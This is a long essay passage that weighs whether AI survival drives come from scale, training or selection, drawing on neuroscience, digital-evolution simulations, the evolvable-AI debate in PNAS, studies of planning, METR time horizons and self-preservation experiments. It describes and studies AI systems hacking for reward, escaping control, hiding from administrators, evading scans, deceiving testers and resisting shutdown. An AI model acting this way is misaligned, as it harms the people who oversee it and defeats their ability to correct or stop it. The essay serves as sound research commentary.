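There is similar evidence for thirst, itch and nausea. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced each of them. These experiments, together with the animals that ate and defended themselves without a cortex, make it very unlikely that enlarging the learning subsystem created survival drives. A larger learning subsystem can help an already hungry animal remember where it found food or work out how to reach it.

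### Where an AI system could get drives

An AI system modelled on the learning subsystem would not necessarily be safe. Jeff Hawkins, a technology entrepreneur who also studies the brain, has argued roughly the opposite. In Byrnes's paraphrase, Hawkins regards the cortex as being like a map on a table, with no goals of its own. Hawkins attributes greed and self-preservation to older parts of the brain, which he isn't trying to copy. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex and leave it unused. A useful system needs something to direct its learning, and whether it is safe depends on what that is.

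*Inner alignment in salt starved rats* compares AI programmers to an animal's genes, because programmers write the code that rewards the learning algorithm. Programmers can therefore create drives that no animal has. Byrnes imagines a system rewarded for increasing a company's bank balance. It would work well until it could hack the bank's website. It might also try to escape human control to keep increasing the balance, which would be derived self-preservation.

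A language model differs from the brain-like systems Byrnes has in mind because its reward normally operates only during training. The hypothalamus sends signals throughout an animal's life, so hunger returns every day. Once a language model is released, nothing in it monitors an energy supply or sends stronger signals as that supply runs down. Any drive it has must be a tendency stored in its parameters.

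Chen and Macosko think current AI may be hard to control because developers train a powerful learner first and shape its behaviour afterwards, without the many opposing drives that keep an animal's behaviour in balance. They suggest that the steering subsystem could inform the design of AI. This might help if engineers copied something like compassion, which they also count as an innate drive. But evolution shaped the innate drives as a whole to serve survival and reproduction, so a faithful copy would include the survival drive that worries people.

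Text could be another source of drives, one that rats don't have. The study of agents in a simulated world suggested that models absorb reasoning about survival from human writing. A larger model might reproduce that reasoning more accurately, but it might also be better at distinguishing a frightened person from software, and so be less likely to apply the reasoning to itself.

Human goals show how far learning can extend innate drives. Byrnes gives the example of wanting to get out of debt. The steering subsystem has no concept of debt, so the goal must come from innate drives interacting with what a person has learned. Hunger strikers, who refuse food for a political cause, are a hard case for his view that all motivation ultimately comes from the steering subsystem. Byrnes could attribute their decision to innate social drives such as a sense of fairness, but nobody inherits the cause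 or the idea of a hunger strike. The growth of the learning subsystem may therefore have greatly expanded what people can want, even if it didn't create the underlying drives.

An AI system could acquire new goals in a similar way. Byrnes thinks a system that starts from scratch probably needs a built-in reward for curiosity, but that programmers could later turn that reward off. By then the system might have learned that looking for new information helps it design a better solar cell, so it would keep looking. It could also learn to avoid interruptions for the same reason.

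## Simulated evolution and the effect of selection

Stimulating a few hundred cells can make a mouse eat, but this doesn't show how mice came to have those cells. If natural selection is responsible, organisms under selection should come to look after themselves even when their networks are very small. Researchers can't rerun animal evolution to check this, but with simulated organisms they can choose the size of the networks, follow every birth and death, and repeat the run without selection.

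### What evolution needs

Natural selection doesn't require DNA or living cells. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich start from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals in a population must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit those differences. Most computer viruses don't meet all three. They copy themselves, and some spread further than others, but the copies don't mutate, so no new variants arise for selection to act on.

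Selection favours whatever leaves the most copies, which is not always whatever lives longest. Suppose a population of programs changes from one day to the next according to

N(t + 1) = (s + b) N(t)

where N(t) is the number of programs on day t, s is the share that survive the day and b is the average number of copies each one makes. A program that never dies but makes only one copy every ten days has s = 1 and b = 0.1, so its numbers grow by 10 per cent a day. A program that always dies by evening but makes three copies first has s = 0 and b = 3, so its numbers triple. Pacific salmon, which die after spawning, are a living example of the second strategy. Selection therefore produces a survival drive only where staying alive helps an organism to reproduce. In animals it usually does, because they have to live long enough to breed.

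### Parasites without brains

The ecologist Tom Ray created a digital world called Tierra more than 30 years ago. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how Tierra's programs copied themselves inside a computer's memory, with occasional errors, and competed for memory and processor time. Ray gave them no other goal. Shorter programs spread first because they copied themselves faster. Then parasites appeared, which could reproduce only with the help of other programs.

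According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the parasites skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from nearby hosts. The hosts evolved resistance, and then hyper-parasites, which live off parasites, appeared. Some programs began to cooperate, and cheats then invaded the cooperative groups. None of these programs had a neural network, and the most successful early ones had become smaller, so exploiting others required neither intelligence nor an increase in size.

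Tierra is not the only simulation in which parasites evolved. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* (2021) reports one that began with a hand-designed program for copying other programs. Short parasites arose almost immediately and had an advantage because copying them took less time. Mutations also produced parasites by deleting part of a program, which left it unable to copy others. The paper adds that these parasites could get past the defences of the programs they came from because they still resembled them.

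Complexity can also result from this kind of conflict. In Avida, another digital world, programs earned rewards for performing logic tasks, and more complex functions evolved repeatedly when hosts and parasites evolved together. *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, 2026) found that the environment's tasks changed how programs copied themselves, and that copying changed how they evolved to solve problems.

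A parasite in Tierra is selfish only in the sense that its reproduction harms another program. To look for anything closer to hunger or fear, researchers need organisms that can sense their surroundings and have to find food.

### Polyworld

Polyworld is a simulated ecology whose agents have simple vision and a small set of actions. A neural network controls each agent, and offspring inherit the network's wiring with changes. The only measure of success is survival and reproduction. Williams (2019), in *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Behavior*, analysed how the networks changed as the agents evolved a successful survival strategy.

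The networks moved towards a small-world structure, in which neurons form local clusters but a signal can still cross the network in a few steps. Their activity moved towards the boundary between order and chaos, and they processed information more effectively. Random mutation alone might have caused these changes, so Williams compared them with those under neutral evolution, in which selection did not favour useful traits. The changes were significantly greater with selection, and greater still in more difficult worlds, where survival required more complex behaviour.

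Polyworld's agents had to survive from the first generation, and their brains became more complex because complexity helped them do so. The argument from growth assumes the opposite order, in which brains become more complex and drives follow. But Williams defines adaptive behaviour as any action that supports the survival of an individual or species, so the results concern how well the agents survived. An agent with a complex network can survive well without representing survival as a goal.

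### The Kempner Institute study

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025), from Harvard's Kempner Institute and elsewhere, describes a much larger simulation. Its agents live on a grid of squares and need water, energy and biomass. Every action uses energy and water. An agent that runs out of either soon loses its health and dies, leaving whatever it was carrying on its square. An agent that collects enough biomass can reproduce, and its offspring receives a copy of its neural network with small random changes to the weights. Agents receive no reward and learn nothing during their lives.

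The researchers varied what the agents could sense and how large their world was. All agents could sense their own condition and the resources on their square. Some also had a compass, and some of those could also see a patch of 7 × 7 squares. The worlds ranged from 64 × 64 squares, with 128 agents at the start, to 1024 × 1024, with 32,768. The largest populations exceeded 60,000.

In a world with a beach, agents without a compass wandered inland, failed to find their way back to the water and died. In one run, this left nearly all the biomass on land, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. Agents with a compass began just as badly. But in a typical run, after about 150,000 steps, some started walking inland to eat and returning to drink, which Bejjani and colleagues call mining. The miners had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population remained largely stable until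 the run ended at two million steps. Agents with a compass evolved mining in every run in worlds of 256 × 256 squares or larger.

The table gives the results for agents with a compass in four other landscapes, each with four runs on a 512 × 512 grid.

| Landscape | Runs in which mining evolved | Runs that ended in extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Island | 4 | 0 |
| Isthmus | 4 | 0 |
| Channel | 3 | 1 |
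| Lake | 2 | 2 |

Bejjani and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because an agent on the island or isthmus always reaches water by walking straight east or west, whereas no rule that simple works for the channel or the lake. Four runs are too few to be sure that the landscapes differ in difficulty.

In an ocean world where agents could attack each other, those with vision moved less, ate more and had larger populations. They attacked fairly rarely, but about three quarters of their attacks killed. This looks like hunting, since an agent can eat what its victim leaves behind. However, agents without vision sometimes also had high kill rates in large worlds, apparently when they crowded into clusters.

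Each agent's network had only about 10,000 to 25,000 parameters, which is close to the number of chemical synapses in the worm *C. elegans*, as far as parameters and synapses can be compared. Qwen-3 (14B) has at least 560,000 times as many parameters as one agent. Very few parameters are therefore enough for a network to behave as if it had needs, provided that selection has shaped it.

The behaviour is also much simpler than it looks. The agents have no memory, so they cannot recall where they last found food. A rule such as "walk west when short of water" would be enough to bring a miner home without any planning. The rule might not amount to a survival drive either, because such a drive has to hold across situations. Moving agents that evolved on the island to the lake would test this. If they walked west and died of thirst, they would have inherited a useful habit rather than a general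 tendency to stay alive.

Bejjani and colleagues present their work as a form of scaling, but they enlarged the world and its population and kept the networks small. The study's leader, Aaron Walsman, is quoted in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) as saying this helped because a larger population is less likely to die out from something harmful early on, which gives useful behaviours more time to become established. The researchers built hunger, health and death into the simulation, so the study shows that selection can produce behaviour that meets such needs, but not that the needs appear on their own in a large enough system.

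### Breeders and ecosystems

The simulated organisms were tiny and lived in worlds built for evolution, so applying these results to modern AI requires a forecast. Ilya Sutskever, who presented the graph of brain sizes, made one in an interview that Boudry and Friederich quote. He warned that if developers failed to program advanced AI correctly, natural selection would favour systems that "prioritize their own survival above all else". On this argument, the danger comes from selection, whatever the size of the network.

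In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels defined evolvable AI in the journal PNAS as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In their abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, they distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, while in the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens.

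Developers already breed prompts and models in this way. A more ambitious example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version of it and tests the result. Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people still choose the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring.

In an ecosystem, nobody makes that choice. If an agent can copy itself onto rented servers, a variant that keeps copying itself after its task is done can become more common than one that stops, even if nobody wants it to. A variant that hides from administrators or uses computing power that somebody else has paid for gains a similar advantage. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry therefore expect cheating, parasitism and deception in ecosystem scenarios, as happened with Tierra's much simpler programs.

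Attempts to control evolving AI could make matters worse. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares them to antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria unless they kill every bacterium. Suppose 100 million ordinary copies of a program are spreading online, along with 100 copies of a harder-to-detect variant. Each day a security scan deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies and half of the variants, and every survivor then makes three more copies. After four days there are 256 ordinary copies and 1,600 variants. The variants are doubling every day, even though the scan seems to be working because the total has fallen from 100 million to fewer than 2,000.

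Control can succeed in this example without being perfect, because the variants would also die out if the scan deleted more than 75 per cent of them. But before the old variants have all disappeared, a new one might evolve that evades the improved scan.

None of this requires great intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of the mammals it infects. But more capable AI systems could evolve faster, because they might design improvements instead of waiting for lucky mutations, and could pass on what they had learned.

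### The domestication argument

Boudry and Friederich wrote before the PNAS paper, in response to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that competition between companies already satisfies Lewontin's conditions and will produce selfish AI. They accept that the conditions may hold, but regard them as a bare minimum from which one can infer little about the outcome. Their reply does not rely on Zador and LeCun's claim that AI systems never went through natural selection.

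Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems to domesticated animals. AI developers can predict some of the effects of a change, borrow ideas from rivals and replace a whole design at once, none of which happens when mutations are blind. Developers can also select for obedience, as dog breeders did, so fierce competition between products need not favour those that fight for their own survival. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make highly capable AI systems resist being switched off if the systems "went feral" and reproduced without supervision.

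Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk, which don't help a cow escape, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help an AI escape. Boudry answers that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. Chess programs are a weak test, because they can only choose chess moves, and an agent with access to computers and the internet has more ways to resist control.

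They also object that control of AI is already scattered. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published, and some people will select for attention-grabbing or criminal uses. Boudry replies that it is still selective breeding when many people do it. Thousands of farmers with different preferences shaped medieval crops, and a criminal who trains an AI for fraud is selecting traits the criminal wants.

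Boudry is right that this isn't blind selection, but breeders select deliberately too, and they still produce traits they never wanted. Pugs struggle to breathe because people bred them for flat faces. Selecting agents that finish long tasks could likewise make them resist interruption as a side effect.

### The exchange in PNAS

In a July 2026 letter in PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, Boudry argued that the April paper had overstated how close a dangerous form of evolution is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that uncertainty is no reason to wait when the possible harm includes the collapse of society. They added that even breeding can go wrong, because people judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

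Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders judged dogs by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. The comparison is fair when people merely don't understand how a system works, but it would fail if an AI system could recognise a test and behave differently during it. He also argues that deceiving people gives a deployed language model no evolutionary advantage, because its future copies do not depend on whether the deception works. This counts against an evolved drive to deceive, though a model could still deceive people because its training rewarded the behaviour.

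The sides also disagree about how to interpret self-copying. Müller and colleagues cite one study in which AI systems replicated without an explicit prompt and another in which they copied themselves by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but say that it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. For the copies to evolve, they would also need heritable differences that affect how many further copies they make. Hardware is another constraint, since Qwen-3 (14B) takes up 28 gigabytes, while the largest networks in the Kempner study take up about 50 kilobytes.

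Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI but thinks that some will eventually escape or be released. He expects a long contest between attackers and defenders, as with computer viruses, rather than the end of the world. But he and Friederich say that most computer viruses do not mutate, so the success of antivirus software may be a poor guide to AI systems that do. A reader of his essay offers a different reason for optimism, which is that feral AI might keep some of its earlier obedience, just as feral dogs, which descend from domesticated ones, still tend to lick people more than bite them. How long the AI stayed obedient would depend on how fast it reproduced and how much disobedience helped it spread.

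Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to tell when an AI system is close to evolving. They would check whether the system can create new instances of itself, pass on changes to its prompts, memory or code, generate variation, and act on its environment through tools such as web browsers or cloud servers, and whether it faces selection pressure. A small agent that rewrites its own instructions, saves them for its successors and rents its own servers could pass all these checks, while a chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations and cannot start new copies of itself would fail several, however many more parameters it has.

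## Planning and consistent pursuit of goals in language models

Evolving programs can acquire habits that help them survive while their networks stay tiny. Language models are closer to the opposite case, because developers have made them hundreds of times larger without natural selection. If growth alone produces planning and steady goals, larger models should plan further ahead and pursue their goals more consistently than smaller ones.

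### Jumps in ability

Researchers first argued about whether new abilities arrive suddenly as models grow. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples. On tests such as three-digit addition, models of many sizes scored close to zero, and then a somewhat larger model did much better. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted this improvement. Planning might also appear suddenly, as arithmetic seemed to.

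Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. A test that gives credit only when every digit is right hides gradual improvement in the individual digits. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, most of the jumps turned into smooth curves.

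Tasks with many steps have the same property. If a model completes each step with probability p and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is

P = pⁿ

If a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets 90 per cent of steps right succeeds 12 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step it succeeds 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 82 per cent of the time. Making fewer errors per step can therefore look like a new ability to someone who measures only completed tasks.

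The jump still matters to anyone who relies on the finished task or worries about what a model could do with it. But a model could complete all 20 steps by reacting well to each one as it comes, so researchers who want to know whether it plans have to look at what happens before it acts.

### Looking for plans inside the network

The clearest example of planning comes from rhyme. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and examined the network's activity while it wrote the next line. The model's line ended with "a starving rabbit", which rhymes with "grab it" and explains why he wanted the carrot. Before the model began that line, the network already had an active feature for "rabbit", meaning a pattern of activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept. The researchers had guessed that the model composed word by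 word and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

A feature can be active without affecting anything, so the researchers altered features to see what changed. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes two of their tests. When they suppressed the feature for words that rhyme with "it", the line ended with "jaguar". When they kept the rhyme and suppressed only "rabbit", the line ended with "habit", the model's next choice. They could also insert a word, such as "green", and the model would restructure the line to lead up to it. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time.

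This is planning by the definition in the first section, because the model represents a later word and chooses earlier words to suit it. But the planning covers only one line of verse, and an experiment on one model can't show whether planning depends on model size.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* compares five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and separates two abilities that the rabbit example combines. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words in between so that they fit. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but the word "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the representation has not shaped the words in between.

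The easiest test was the choice between "a" and "an" after phrases such as "Someone who handles financial records is" (an accountant). The two smallest models always wrote "a". The middle two did gradually better, and the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases where it was correct. In a similar test with numbers, models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", because they didn't use the answer early enough to choose the verb.

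When the researchers switched off the features for the upcoming noun, models that had succeeded became less likely to write "an". Making the same features five times stronger where a model had failed greatly improved its performance. This worked even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests that they already had a weaker form of the mechanism. This kind of planning seems to develop gradually as models get larger.

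In a harder test, on rhyme, the researchers gave each model 985 opening lines to complete as couplets. The largest model produced a true rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, and the researchers could redirect it to a different rhyme in about 40 per cent of attempts, so it was planning forward. But it showed no sign of planning backwards, because the words it wrote before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words had. Claude 3.5 Haiku did plan backwards in its poems. Anthropic has not published that model's size, so we can't tell whether size explains the difference.

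*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests that planning is hard to learn, so a model learns it only after exhausting simpler ways to predict text. Pretraining may also do little to encourage planning. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies the word anyway, and the model can then predict "accountant" without having planned for it. In some forms of reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may encourage planning more. This resembles Mugan and MacIver's explanation of why planning helps animals more on land than in water, since in both cases planning develops where it brings an advantage.

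The Qwen-3 models used different internal circuits to plan for articles and for rhymes, rather than a single planning mechanism, and a model could plan for one and not the other. A larger model has room to learn more of these separate skills, which is quite different from gaining a general ability to plan once it reaches a certain size.

Two other studies extend the evidence to more models. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) tested whether features of a model's whole response could be predicted from its internal activity before it wrote the response. Across ten models from four families, the predictions were more accurate for larger models within each family, but size did not predict the results across families, so differences in design or training probably matter too. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* raises an objection that also applies to this method, which is that predictable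 output need not be planned. For example, a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict far ahead, but it does not plan. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) developed a simpler way to intervene and used it to change rhymes and answers to questions in many models.

All these models are small by current standards. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of the length of task that GPT-6 Astra, a leading model OpenAI released in September 2026, can complete half the time without writing out its reasoning. The post puts that length, measured by how long the tasks take people, between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same forecasters had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. A model that can do this much unwritten reasoning could form plans that nobody can read. But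 long calculations and puzzles don't always require a plan, and the estimate doesn't show how much of the progress came from size.

### METR's time horizons

Most of the evidence about longer tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, and the model may take much less.

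*Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* explains where the human times come from. METR paid people to attempt the tasks, with extra money for speed or success, and took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. It then gave the same tasks to language models with no time limit. From the results, METR fits a curve for each model that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

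where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. Suppose β is 1 and the horizon is 16 hours. The model then completes 80 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 64-hour tasks. A horizon of 16 hours therefore does not mean that a model can reliably do two days' work.

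GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of about two seconds. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis, calculates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

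The most recent values are also the least certain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because the best models now complete most of its current tasks. It also described its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the results increasingly depend on choices in the analysis. When METR corrected one mistake in its statistical model, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent, while those of earlier models changed less. An error of that size makes little difference to a rise from seconds to hours, but it matters for judging whether progress sped up this year.

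A longer horizon does not have to come from planning further ahead. In the earlier example, where any mistake ruins the task, a model succeeds half the time on tasks of roughly

n ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

steps. That is about 69 steps if it gets 99 per cent of them right and about 138 if it gets 99.5 per cent right. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon even if the model looks no further ahead than before. Real agents can also recover from mistakes. An agent that runs its program, reads the error message and tries again may finish a long task mostly by trial and error.

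The time horizons don't isolate the effect of scale either. Between GPT-2 and today's models, developers added reinforcement learning on long tasks, gave models tools and improved the software that runs them as agents. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. If so, more training compute can't explain why GPT-5 was the stronger model. *METR Time Horizons* links the recent pace to spending on reinforcement learning, and forecasts that progress will slow once this spending takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets, since that share can't keep growing as fast.

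A better test would vary size and post-training separately. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for the Qwen-3 family. Accuracy rose with size in every version, but it rose faster in those with reinforcement learning for reasoning, which suggests that size and post-training multiply each other's effects. The comparison is confounded, however, because only the reasoning models wrote out their thoughts before answering.

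### Ranking animals, people and machines

A long time horizon doesn't show that a model has a steady goal of its own, because METR's tasks come with a goal and end when the work is done. An agent might work for hours on an assigned task and have no particular goal afterwards.

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suspected that more intelligent systems are generally less coherent, meaning that one consistent set of goals explains less of their behaviour. He pointed out that humans are the cleverest animals but pursue inconsistent goals and often sabotage themselves.

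He tested this with 14 volunteers from neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 entries in all. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. Within each of three categories, living creatures, organisations and machine learning models, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

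The survey measures opinions, and the volunteers often disagreed about which entries were coherent, though they mostly agreed about which were intelligent. They may also have confused coherence with simplicity. Sohl-Dickstein notes that a crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone and seem less so only because we understand fewer of its actions. He calls the survey a pilot experiment.

The volunteers ranked machine learning models as far less coherent than living creatures judged equally intelligent. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that natural selection may be the reason, because it preserves greater intelligence only in animals that use it to improve their fitness. If he is right, a network would not acquire this coherence merely by growing.

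Lower coherence would not necessarily make a system less effective. Sohl-Dickstein treats effective capability as roughly the product of total capability and the share applied coherently. If total capability rises from 10 to 30 while the coherent share falls from 80 to 50 per cent, effective capability still rises from 8 to 15. For this reason, Jakub argues in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* that we should ask how much a system influences its surroundings rather than how coherent it is.

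### Measuring inconsistent mistakes

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein helped to replace the opinions with measurements. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues gave models the same tasks many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part, such as always choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. They define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance:

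incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A model's incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, can rise even as its bias and variance both fall. For example, a model with a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.15 has a total error of 0.25 and an incoherence of 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. A better model with a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.04 has a total error of 0.05 but an incoherence of 0.8.

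Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model chooses the wrong one with probability q. If error is measured by squared differences, squared bias is 2q² and variance is 2q(1 − q), so incoherence, which is variance's share of the total, is 1 − q. Two models that both score 90 per cent on a long test of such questions can therefore differ in incoherence. If one model gets the same tenth of the questions wrong every time, its incoherence is 0, while a model with a one in ten chance of failing each question has an incoherence of 0.9. The measure shows whether a model repeats its mistakes, but repeated mistakes need not come from a wrong goal, since a model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia has a consistent false belief.

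The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen-3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired real software, and answered questions about their own attitudes, for example to being modified. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 attempts at each question or task.

The length of reasoning had the clearest effect. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty could have been the cause. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same questions. Accuracy was similar, but incoherence was considerably higher in the long attempts. However, telling a model to reason for longer usually reduced incoherence slightly.

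Model size had a less regular effect. On easy questions, larger Qwen-3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Both the consistent and inconsistent parts of the error shrank as models grew, but on hard questions the inconsistent part shrank more slowly. Google's Gemma 3 models behaved similarly on hard questions, while Meta's Llama 3 models were an exception on the general knowledge test.

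Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to pursue a goal step by step. Each network learned to imitate a program that moves towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface, and then had to move towards it on its own over 2,048 steps. Larger networks ended up closer to the goal, but bias fell faster than variance as size increased. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the networks learned what to aim for before they learned to pursue it reliably.

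Small random errors tend to accumulate over many steps unless something corrects them. Averaging several independent attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts. In the earlier example, averaging ten attempts would reduce the variance from 0.15 to 0.015 and incoherence from 0.6 to 0.13. But averaging can't correct an action an agent has already taken and can't undo, such as deleting a database.

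### What the measure leaves out

The forum critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the study defines coherence in a technical sense but draws conclusions about coherence in the ordinary sense. By the technical definition, a rock is perfectly coherent, while a superintelligence that made very few mistakes, all of them different, would be extremely incoherent. It also argues that the study's abstract emphasised the few results in which larger models were less coherent. In Gemma 3, for example, incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of general knowledge questions.

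In one reply, the researchers' side accepted that "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues now use "error incoherence" in their summary and describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. That is a fair reading of the evidence, because the experiments don't show that goals become either steadier or less steady as models grow.

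The finding that incoherence rises with longer reasoning withstands criticism better, and even by the critique's account, the paper could have reported it honestly. One commenter called it trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes, but mistakes can be consistent. In the two-answer example, a question that a model gets wrong more often has lower incoherence, so incoherence did not have to rise with longer reasoning.

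Another commenter pointed out that varied behaviour is sometimes best. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and a novelist wants a model to produce different ideas each time. A system could vary its actions like this while its goal stayed the same.

The measure also works poorly for deceptive models. A model that behaved well in tests so that it could pursue another goal later would make few errors in them, and those few might well be inconsistent. Someone defending the study replied that a highly capable system with the wrong goal should usually find the best way to pursue it, and so fail in the same way each time. This is reasonable for systems that act openly on their goals, but it doesn't cover one that is waiting for an opportunity.

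Training could also make a model pursue a wrong goal more consistently. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, so what counted as success differed little from what the developers wanted. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may become better at earning that reward. In that case, Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate the remaining error. They therefore recommend more research on badly specified goals, even though they expect many future failures to resemble industrial accidents.

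Some of the researchers' questions dealt with survival. When asked one about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposing answers on almost every attempt. The researchers chose this question because its answers varied so much. A survival drive should produce more stable answers, although a model's answers about disconnection may differ from how it acts when it can prevent it.

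## Experiments on self-preservation in language models

Claude Sonnet 4 gave unstable answers about disconnection, but answering a question has no consequences for a model. In other experiments, models could act, and some attacked a rival for its energy, copied themselves to another server or kept working after an order to shut down. A survival drive could explain any of these actions, but there are at least three other explanations.

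A model that acts to preserve itself in an experiment might be following an instruction, such as an order to finish a task whatever happens. It might be imitating human text, in which characters who face death usually resist it. Or it might be showing derived self-preservation, which means protecting itself in order to achieve some other goal. A single episode often fits all three explanations, so researchers need to change the conditions and see whether the behaviour changes too.

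| Explanation | Goal removed | Training text changed | Survival irrelevant or costly to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following an instruction | Stops | Little change | Stops once the instructions make the priorities clear |
| Imitating human text | Continues if the scene still resembles a survival story | Changes with the text | Depends on how the prompt describes the scene |
| Derived self-preservation | Stops | Little change, unless the model's goals change | Stops |
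| Survival drive | Continues | Little change, unless the drive came from the text | Continues |

More than one explanation can apply at once. For example, an instruction can give a model a goal, and the model can then preserve itself as a means to that goal. A model could also, in principle, acquire a lasting drive from human writing. If so, different training text would prevent the drive, but rewording a scenario after training should make little difference.

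### What models say about shutdown

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues gave questionnaires to language models of different sizes. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), larger models expressed a stronger preference for preserving their goals, and models with more post-training on human ratings expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. These results support the argument that survival drives grow with scale, but they cover only what models write about themselves, and the models tested are now several generations old. Larger models may also have been better at imitating stories about AI, in which machines often refuse to be switched off.

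Later results are less consistent. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) examined longer reasoning instead of larger models. Of the models it covered, only Claude Sonnet 4 consistently expressed more self-preservation when it reasoned longer, and its responses often included doubt about whether the preference was real or a "simulated response". *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that extended prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, while more restrictive prompts reduced it in most of them. This sensitivity to wording fits imitation better than a persistent drive.

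### A simulated world with food and rivals

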